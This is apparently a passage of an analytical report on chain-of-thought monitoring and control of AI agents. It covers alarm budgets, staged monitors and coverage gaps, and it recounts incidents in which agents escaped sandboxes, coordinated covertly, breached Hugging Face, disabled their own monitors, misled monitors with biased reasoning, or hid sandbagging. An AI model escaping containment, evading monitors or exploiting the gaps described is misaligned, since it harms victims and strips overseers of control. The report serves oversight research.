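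Even 500 alarms may be optimistic. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* describes a 2025 test in which people spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript. At that speed, 500 alarms would take about 860 hours. The readers weren't very accurate either, with an AUC of 0.65. AUC is the probability that a judge rates a random harmful run as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best AI monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.87, but to catch most sabotage it would have had to flag more than one in five harmless actions. Newer monitors are probably better, but they would have to be many times better to make human review of every alarm practical.

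### Filtering alarms in stages

In the expanded internal monitoring that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026, AI systems do most of the reviewing. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that activation probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity and need little compute, screen much of the traffic. They are allowed to raise many false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive workloads, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network logs to determine whether to alert a person.

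Some invented figures show why this could work. Suppose the probes catch 95% of harmful sessions and flag 10% of clean ones, and the reviewer and the investigator each pass on 90% of the real alarms they receive and 5% of the false ones. For the million sessions above, people would receive about 250 false alarms and 7.7 real ones, which fits within the budget of 500. The detection rate would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 77%.

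The drawback of this improvement is that a harmful session must now be flagged at every stage to reach a person. Adding a second monitor that can raise its own alarm has the opposite effect, because an attempt must then evade both monitors. False alarms would also probably fall more slowly than in the example, since a harmless session that one AI model flags will often be flagged by the next. A test of any one stage, or of a specialised monitor outside the system, therefore doesn't measure the rate at which harmful sessions reach someone who can stop them.

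OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. This is a sensible way to find what the probes often miss, but it offers little protection against rare events. If the probes miss two harmful sessions, there is about a 10% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. Activity from frontier training runs and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes to the reviewer.

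### The Hugging Face incident

A monitor that does well in tests is no help if it isn't running. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Agents running mainly on an unreleased research model escaped their isolated environment, cooperated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face while looking for help with their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was already monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but its CoT monitors did not run on these evaluations.

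| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents during a training run |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage that the agents caused |
| 8 July | With evaluations running again, agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
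| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A conventional security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |

OpenAI said in August that the CoT monitoring it had in place by then would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running at the time. This is plausible because the agents were blunt in their reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part because they considered it unethical.

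Somebody at OpenAI had seen part of the problem about six weeks before the breach. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. Their team removed the exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and let the evaluations resume. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had drawn the right conclusion, and people at OpenAI had already failed to do that with a real warning.

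The models' behaviour didn't carry over from one setting to another either. The evaluation ran without many of the safeguards that surround OpenAI's released models. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during these tasks could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with the software and standing instructions of the production version of ChatGPT. Developers should be careful about applying a misbehaviour rate measured in one environment to another, where the rate could be higher or lower.

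### What a replay can show

For its October account, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today.

The replay is useful evidence because the agents' behaviour was real and nobody had written it to suit a monitor. It also involved long sequences of actions, which short tests often lack. A successful replay shows that the recorded activity contained enough evidence for the current system to recognise it, and gives an estimate of how long recognition takes.

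The replay is much weaker evidence about how the monitors would handle the next incident. OpenAI knew what it was looking for, and while investigating the attack it deliberately improved a monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved. If the monitors in the replay inherited those improvements, they were tested on behaviour they had already been improved to catch. The sample is also tiny. By the same reasoning that gives the rule of three, catching one independent incident out of one rules out only detection rates below 5%. And developers can replay only the incidents they know about, which tend to be the conspicuous ones. This one caused an outage and a break-in that the victim noticed.

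A recording also can't show what the agents would have done if someone had interrupted them or if they had known about a monitor. The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it reasoned openly about what it was doing. A model with GPT-6 Astra's control over its chain of thought might leave less to read, although its actions would still be visible. The replay doesn't separate the evidence in the chain of thought from the evidence in the actions. OpenAI's auto-review system, another safeguard, also flagged many of the dangerous actions when the company ran it on a sample of the recorded runs, so the chain of thought may not have been essential.

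The replay also does not measure false alarms, since a system that flagged everything would have flagged the attack too. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) points out that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the result, and that OpenAI's October account gives no numerical detection rates.

A real case from September is better evidence in one respect, because it tested the response as well as the monitors. A model in training exploited a fault in network settings to reach the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment. The monitors didn't prevent the escape, but they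 gave people a good chance to stop anything that might have followed. But this is a single success, and developers don't automatically find out about the cases their monitors miss.

### Whether the response comes in time

Eighteen minutes is fast enough to prevent some harms but too slow to prevent others. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Bloomberg reporters Metz and Stone, reports that the agents did much of the work of the Hugging Face intrusion within 13 hours. Under rules that OpenAI set in August, an alert should go out within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responding within an hour would have left plenty of time to interrupt the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database with one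 command. The monitoring increases the compute needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

False alarms also slow the response to real ones, which can make the real ones useless. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, OpenAI pages staff round the clock only for frontier training. If an alert about another workload arrives at six in the evening and waits until nine the next morning, the delay is 15 hours, longer than the 13 hours above.

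To prevent harm that happens quickly, a monitor has to intervene before the model acts. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended. These reviews can reveal a pattern of misbehaviour and help prevent the next case, but they can't undo a completed action. By October, OpenAI was checking frontier training and internal Codex use at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work, and it planned to check at least every 30 minutes.

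Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter arrangement for its evaluations. A classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking could prevent even very fast harm, but every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. At a 1% false alarm rate, a blocking monitor would stop 10,000 of every million harmless sessions, and few customers would tolerate that. Developers may find it easier to use blocking in their own evaluations than in products, so a result from either setting shouldn't count as evidence about the other.

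### How much traffic the monitors cover

METR had examined monitoring inside several laboratories before the July incident. For a risk assessment published in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment" (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026), meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. It did not conclude that any had done so. The finding concerns what a whole organisation would notice, so it is much closer to the claim of adequate monitoring than any score for a single monitor.

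In a second exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each placed one researcher at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. At that coverage, a monitor that flags 95% of the harmful sessions it receives would detect between 71% and 89% of all harmful sessions, even if every eligible session reached it.

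OpenAI had reported much better coverage in March, when it put unmonitored agent activity at less than 0.1%, according to AiNews. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI was describing its coding agents at that time, while the reviewers counted traffic from particular models some months later. This is a good reason to state what a coverage percentage is a percentage of.

The calculation assumes that misbehaviour is as common in monitored traffic as in unmonitored traffic. That may not be true, because an agent's actions can affect what is monitored. OpenAI reported in October that two agents had disabled or weakened monitoring during internal coding jobs, and it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

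METR and Redwood also found several vulnerabilities that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them and is still working on one, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes. Their findings describe the system as of 21 July, before most of the expansion. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers published only a broad summary and that OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. So the review is decent evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps in the first half of 2026, but weak evidence about its monitoring now.

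Since August, OpenAI has required CoT monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. That rule would have covered the evaluations in July. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it also monitors every other environment in which the model can use tools. Its coverage of customers is narrower. A version of the system monitors external tool use by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can choose to receive alerts. Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model, and promises not to retain customers' data can limit the context available to the monitor. A test in which the monitor had the full history may therefore overstate the detection rate for those customers.

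### Reasoning that misleads the monitor

Anthropic's incidents raise a different problem, which is that a monitor may read the relevant reasoning and accept it. Anthropic says that, in cybersecurity evaluations, it told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The earliest break-in happened in April 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to check.

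Anthropic later published an assessment of four incidents, including one it had not disclosed in July. The assessment found that the models' reasoning was biased and had persuaded a monitor, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. For example, a model biased towards continuing its task might explain away each sign that its target is real. A monitor that relies on that explanation would then mistake the activity for an authorised exercise.

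*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, citing Anthropic's assessment, warns that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't deliberately trying to mislead it. An evasion test in which testers tell the model to conceal a plan wouldn't necessarily detect this weakness, which can occur without any plan to conceal. The test results could even lead testers to choose the wrong monitor. Access to the chain of thought usually helps, but when the reasoning is biased, a monitor might do better by ignoring the model's explanation and checking whether the system made an unexpected internet connection. Anthropic's blocking classifier looks for such connections, and the network logs in OpenAI's last automated stage could also be used to find them.

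### What a test report should disclose about the deployed monitor

*Transparency Disclosures* recommends that developers identify any material differences between the monitoring setup they tested and the one in production, particularly limitations of the tested setup that affect confidence in the deployed one. This is a modest request, and a test result is hard to interpret without it. The differences that matter most are these:

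| Possible difference | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model and prompt behind the monitor | OpenAI's monitors caught significantly more when they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol than on two other GPT-5.6 models, partly because OpenAI had tuned the prompt for Sol |
| What the monitor knows to look for | A monitor with instructions to look for one kind of misbehaviour may do much better than one that has to watch for everything |
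| What the monitor can read | A deployed monitor may see only recent messages, or may lack data that the developer has promised not to keep |
| The alarm threshold | A detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate is of little use if staff can handle only 0.05% |
| Where the test ends | A flag from the first stage may never become an alert to a person |
| When the monitor runs | A monitor that reads finished sessions can't stop what happened in them |

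*Transparency Disclosures* excludes from its scope whether the monitor runs on all relevant traffic. A developer could therefore report everything the paper recommends, with excellent results, without revealing that the monitor was switched off for a whole class of evaluations, as OpenAI's was in July. A test report used to support a claim about deployment should also include the share of traffic covered, how the developer counted it, and any large category left out.

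Developers could avoid some of these differences by testing the production system itself. OpenAI, for example, already evaluates its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. A developer could feed such cases into live traffic without warning the people on duty, then measure how many reached a person and how long it took someone to act. The sample would be small, and staff would need a quick way to confirm that a case was a drill. But the test would measure coverage, false alarms and response time, which a test on selected transcripts leaves out.

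## What have developers committed to preserve?

Developers have promised to measure how monitorable their models are, to publish the results and to avoid some training methods that could make the chain of thought misleading. None of these promises guarantees a particular level of monitorability. A model can therefore do very badly in an evasion test without its developer breaking any of them, and that is roughly what happened with GPT-6 Astra.

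### The 2025 position paper

Most of these promises follow requests in a July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its 41 authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as from METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, UK AISI and two universities. One of them was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" called monitorability an opportunity partly because it had already been useful. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks often wrote things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. When models pretended to have goals that people would approve of, their reasoning often revealed this, which could warn a developer before any harm occurred. Reading the chain of thought also helped researchers notice faulty tests, such as those a model had failed because of a bug.

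They called it fragile because ordinary development decisions could destroy it:

- Much longer reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable English.
- Developers could reward the chain of thought itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, which might make it a worse guide to how the model reaches its decisions.
- Training final answers to look good could also change the reasoning, since much the same weights produce both.
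- New architectures could let models do long reasoning in their internal states.

The paper asks developers to create good tests of monitorability, to publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, and to consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, or might accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large improvement in alignment. The paper sets no minimum score and says it is unclear what level would be enough for safety.

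The paper doesn't bind any company, because it gives its authors' views and not necessarily those of their employers. It warns against firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form, because training a model's reasoning directly might improve its alignment. It also makes no recommendation about showing the chain of thought to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but developers might then feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe.

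### Keeping rewards away from the chain of thought

The main practice behind the later commitments is to avoid rewarding or punishing a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought. Suppose a coding task gives one point for passing the tests, and the developer takes a point away if a monitor finds that the model's reasoning contains a plan to cheat. An honest attempt passes the tests 20% of the time, and cheating always passes them.

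| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1 | 1 |

The model gains nothing by hiding its plan unless the penalty is applied. The penalty makes open cheating earn less reward than honesty, so the model may behave better at first. But cheating while hiding the plan earns the most reward, and with enough training the model may learn to do it.

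*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can teach models to stop mentioning their cheating. The monitor could even be weaker than the model it monitored, as when GPT-4o read the reasoning of a model like o3-mini.

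This is good evidence that direct pressure can be harmful, but it doesn't show how much pressure is safe or how much harm indirect pressure does. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, one of the position paper's lead authors said that the effect of indirect pressure at scale was still unclear.

### When graders read the reasoning by accident

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had broken this practice by mistake. Some of its graders, which are language models that score another model's work during training, had been able to read the chain of thought while scoring recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect this kind of training and applying it to past runs.

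OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. When OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, the model's monitorability score did not change.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Suppose that in 0.1% of those attempts, the model wrote that it wanted power, and the grader marked it down. The share of all attempts affected would be

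0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015, or 15 in a million

The review puts this share ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. But even 15 in a million could matter in a very large training run. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case about 150 million would carry this pressure. The model might then learn to stop mentioning its goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not reveal the change. Redwood thinks this kind of suppression is unlikely and tentatively gives it a 3% chance.

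In that scenario, a monitor would probably still catch the model if it took harmful actions, so a control argument might still hold. But the evidence needed for a trustworthiness argument would be gone.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which various amounts of pressure on the chain of thought did not change several of its measured properties. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had. This is decent evidence about the properties OpenAI measured, but a model might learn to stop mentioning bad goals faster than it learns, for example, to sound more confident. Redwood says the case would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had chosen its evidence selectively. A safety case should be able to convince such a reader.

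Anthropic made the same mistake as OpenAI. Redwood notes that Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training, published in September, include a rule that automated graders should not see the chain of thought. The rule is useful because anyone with access to the training records can check whether it was followed. But Redwood warns against focusing too much on it, since a model can also learn bad habits from the outputs of earlier models, and training on final answers can affect the reasoning too. Later research at OpenAI supports part of this warning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control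 over its chain of thought.

### From requests to industry norms

Policy researchers took up the position paper's requests within a few months. In September 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo. The report considers how voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements could keep developers from abandoning readable reasoning, and how compliance could be verified. It recommends that developers publish test results and that governments prepare to check compliance, however large the drawbacks of preserving monitorability are.

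The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made its own recommendations in January 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) proposes four norms:

- Develop monitorability tests and publish the results "as appropriate".
- All else equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods give similar insight into models.
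- Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

The norms about training and architecture apply only "all else equal", which makes them much weaker. A developer adopts a new architecture because it makes models better or cheaper, so all else is almost never equal when the norms would matter. The brief also says that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. However, it suggests that a developer might reject a change that slightly improved capability but made the reasoning much less legible, which is a clear example of a sacrifice that the industry's own body considers reasonable.

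The companies' own statements have mostly been about measurement and disclosure. OpenAI introduced its monitorability tests in December 2025, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) called monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. The speaker in the November 2025 talk welcomed the inclusion of monitorability in system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since reported concerns or difficulties with monitoring their newest models. These reports are useful, but they don't commit the developers to act on any decline they report.

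Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice turns the position paper's request for reporting into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI.

### What an evasion result could breach

Developers can make three kinds of promises about monitorability. They can promise to follow certain practices, such as keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought. They can promise to publish certain information. They can also promise an outcome about the model itself, for example that a monitor will catch at least a stated share of its attempts to misbehave.

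| Statement | What it covers | Would a bad evasion result breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper, July 2025 | Requests for effort and disclosure | No, and it binds no company |
| Delaney and colleagues, September 2025 | Recommendations to developers, governments and researchers | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | Norms of effort and disclosure | No, though hiding the result would go against the norm on publication |
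| OpenAI's rule on graders, September 2026 | Effort | No, but a training record showing that a grader read the reasoning would |
| System cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Disclosure | No, as long as the developer reports it |
| OpenAI's support for an industry-wide commitment, October 2026 | Effort, with no stated terms | No |

A developer can also break a promise of effort with little measured loss of monitorability, as OpenAI did with its graders. With Astra, monitorability fell substantially, although OpenAI is fairly confident that grading put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. Following the practice is therefore a poor substitute for a promise about monitorability itself.

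Promises of effort and disclosure are still useful. A developer has far more control over its training methods than over how a new model turns out, and outsiders know about Astra's decline only because OpenAI and others published their findings. But neither kind of promise supports a claim that a deployed model is adequately monitored, because a developer might do everything it promised and still have a monitor that misses most of the relevant misbehaviour.

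### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability, published the decline and released the model in September 2026. The measuring and reporting clearly met the position paper's standard. OpenAI also gave a reason for the release, that Astra seemed less inclined than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But neither the position paper nor the industry norms set a score that would have ruled out release, so outsiders can't tell whether any evasion result would have changed the decision.

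Critics objected before the release. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI was using a new technique that made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Marcus (2026) replied in *Red Alert* that better monitoring was one of the things that might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that Astra reuses some of its layers before it writes each token, and that critics also worry later models may go much further if this modest change makes a model smarter and more efficient. In November, Winter (2026) argued in *Suspicious Minds*, written with Cullen O'Keefe, that greater capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

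Pachocki called The Information's report "confused" and wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains the argument. The amount of hidden processing depends on how many layers a model can run before it has to write something down. Running the same 100 layers twice allows about as much hidden processing as running 200 different layers once, and nobody had objected when developers built deeper models.

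This is a reasonable reply to the claim that Astra abandoned written reasoning, but a much weaker one to the evasion results. If Astra can hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor, the monitor fails for that behaviour whether or not Astra is much deeper than GPT-4.

Pachocki acknowledges the problem. He warned against starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor, and a few days after the release he published *An Alien Mind*, which Understanding AI describes as explaining why monitorability is both necessary and difficult. The November study he co-authored found that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as their base models get better at predicting text. He and his co-authors concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

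If that is right, the decline is partly a side effect of general progress, and developers can't rely on good training practice alone to stop it. A promise never to release a less monitorable model could then amount to a promise to stop scaling. But the study also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and a developer can choose not to make those changes. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports from its own pre-deployment testing that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

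### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been pressing for a stronger commitment. They had joined OpenAI after writing the position paper, on which Korbak and Balesni were lead authors and Wang was a co-author.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal over the summer for companies to avoid more opaque designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, arguing that companies should agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before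 sharing it.

OpenAI began investigating the leak after The Information's report on Astra. Its security team asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal. A week later, OpenAI fired all three. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

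The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told it was for opening an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked OpenAI to remove that access, and reported the mistake within minutes. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about the loss of monitorability, and Balesni thinks OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

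OpenAI rejects this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specific reasons.

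The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. The researchers have given far more detail, but OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it can't properly publish. Either way, OpenAI dismissed some of the employees who were working hardest on a cross-company commitment, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations.

In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to preserve monitorability and to support open discussion with other safety researchers. They wrote that, as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". If OpenAI agreed to this, it would be promising an outcome, and the Astra results would probably have breached that promise.

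OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but didn't say what the commitment should require. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that OpenAI would express strong support for these requests whether or not it was sincere. He suggests that an early test will be whether OpenAI gives its staff clear and good rules for working with outside safety organisations.

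### Competitive pressure

A developer may want to preserve readable reasoning and still abandon it because a rival might. Delaney and colleagues call this a coordination problem. If a design without readable reasoning performs equally well at lower cost, each company has a reason to switch even when all of them would be better off if nobody did. Suppose that two companies face this choice, with the following invented payoffs for one of them:

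| | The rival keeps readable reasoning | The rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps readable reasoning | 10 | 6 |
| The company switches | 12 | 8 |

The company gains 2 by switching, whatever its rival does. But if both switch, each gets 8 instead of the 10 it would have had if neither had. Delaney and colleagues use "monitorability tax" to mean the overall cost to a developer of preserving monitorability, compared with the benefit to society, which is broader than OpenAI's later use of the term. A larger tax makes a voluntary agreement less likely to hold.

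An agreement can change the result if the expected penalty for breaking it, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain of 2 from switching secretly. The penalty has to be more than 2.5 if outsiders would detect a secret switch 80% of the time, and more than 10 if they would detect it only 20% of the time.

Detection is difficult because companies guard their architectures closely. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, it told employees not to share information about model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. OpenAI's leak investigation also concerned architectural information. Redwood Research has separately proposed that companies report externally verified information about how far their architectures allow reasoning that doesn't appear in the text. Without something like this, companies would have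 to take each other's word about how much of this reasoning their models can do.

### A threshold and a consequence

A promise of outcome needs a stated test, a minimum result, a consequence for falling short and someone other than the developer to check it. For example, a developer might promise the following before it lets a new model work on its own code:

- An outside team will instruct the model to attempt sabotage and hide it on 300 independent tasks.
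- The team must be able to conclude with 95% confidence that the production monitor catches more than 90% of attempts, at a false alarm rate that staff can handle.
- If the result falls short, the model won't get permission to change the code without human approval.

To pass, the monitor would need to catch about 93% of the 300 attempts, missing no more than about 20. An unclear result would count against the developer. The team should also choose tasks on which the monitor is likely to be weak.

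The consequence can be milder than a ban on release. Astra's September results might satisfy a rule about sabotage but would fall far short of one about deliberate underperformance. A sensible consequence would be to require independent checks before OpenAI cites Astra's poor results on dangerous-capability tests as evidence of inability, or relies on its safety research. A developer is more likely to keep this kind of promise than one that would require it to shelve its best model.

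A fixed minimum for each kind of harm also seems better than a rule against any decline. Test scores vary by chance, so under a strict rule developers would be penalised for small changes that mean nothing. But if the rule allowed small declines, they could accumulate. If each new model caught 3% less misbehaviour than the last, ten releases would reduce the catch rate by about a quarter, since 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. A fixed minimum does give developers a reason to train their models to pass the test, so they would also have to promise not to train on it, and the outside team would need to change the tasks regularly.

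The common limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in December are a step towards such a commitment, but how much they would bind a developer depends on which test is used, what score is required and who checks the result.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessments OpenAI arranged in November base evaluators' access on what each assessment needs, and thezvi argues that this falls short of the pledge. Apollo can't publish findings based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An outside team checking a monitorability threshold would need at least that right, and preferably the right to publish the score itself.

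## What should system cards report about monitorability?

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model's ability to evade monitoring from its system card, and developers largely decide what the card includes. Reporting on the subject is recent. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025) notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5, in August 2025, was the first in which a frontier developer explicitly said it monitored a model's chain of thought in real-world use.

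### From GPT-5.4 to Gemini 4 Argon

The Decoder reported that the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to include a controllability score. It was also the first in a standard model release to report uplift. Seven weeks later, OpenAI revised its chain-of-thought section, and some findings reversed. Both versions compare GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking, using a CoT-only monitor at medium reasoning effort.

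| Group of tests | Monitorability in the March version | Monitorability in the April version |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic misalignment | Much better, near 100% | Substantially worse |
| Impossible coding tasks | Worse | Better |
| Memory | Worse | Substantially worse |

System cards should report the version of the test as well as the version of the model with each monitorability score. In March, GPT-5.4's system card suggested that the model was very easy to monitor for agentic misalignment, but the revised card in April suggested the opposite. OpenAI doesn't explain the reversal in the revised card, though it had changed how it filters out noisy results, which may account for some of the difference.

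OpenAI also decided to drop the Anti-Scheming and Memory tests from later cards until it had fixed problems with their grading. This is reasonable if the tests are faulty, but the large declines were on these tests, and readers can no longer track those results. When a developer replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions on the same model at least once. OpenAI did something similar for Astra in September, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to the card.

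Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI added results from the full monitorability suite to its existing cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. They also promise results in future cards for frontier reasoning models, as long as CoT monitorability "remains an important layer" in OpenAI's safety strategy. This condition is a weakness because it would let OpenAI stop reporting once it no longer relied on CoT monitoring. That might happen because monitoring had stopped working, which is when outsiders would most want to see the scores.

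OpenAI has kept reporting so far. The OpenAI card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on monitorability and controllability, the GPT-5.6 card introduced three more test environments, and the Astra card added new evasion tests and results from UK AISI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now report on monitorability too, but they measure it differently, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes:

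| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
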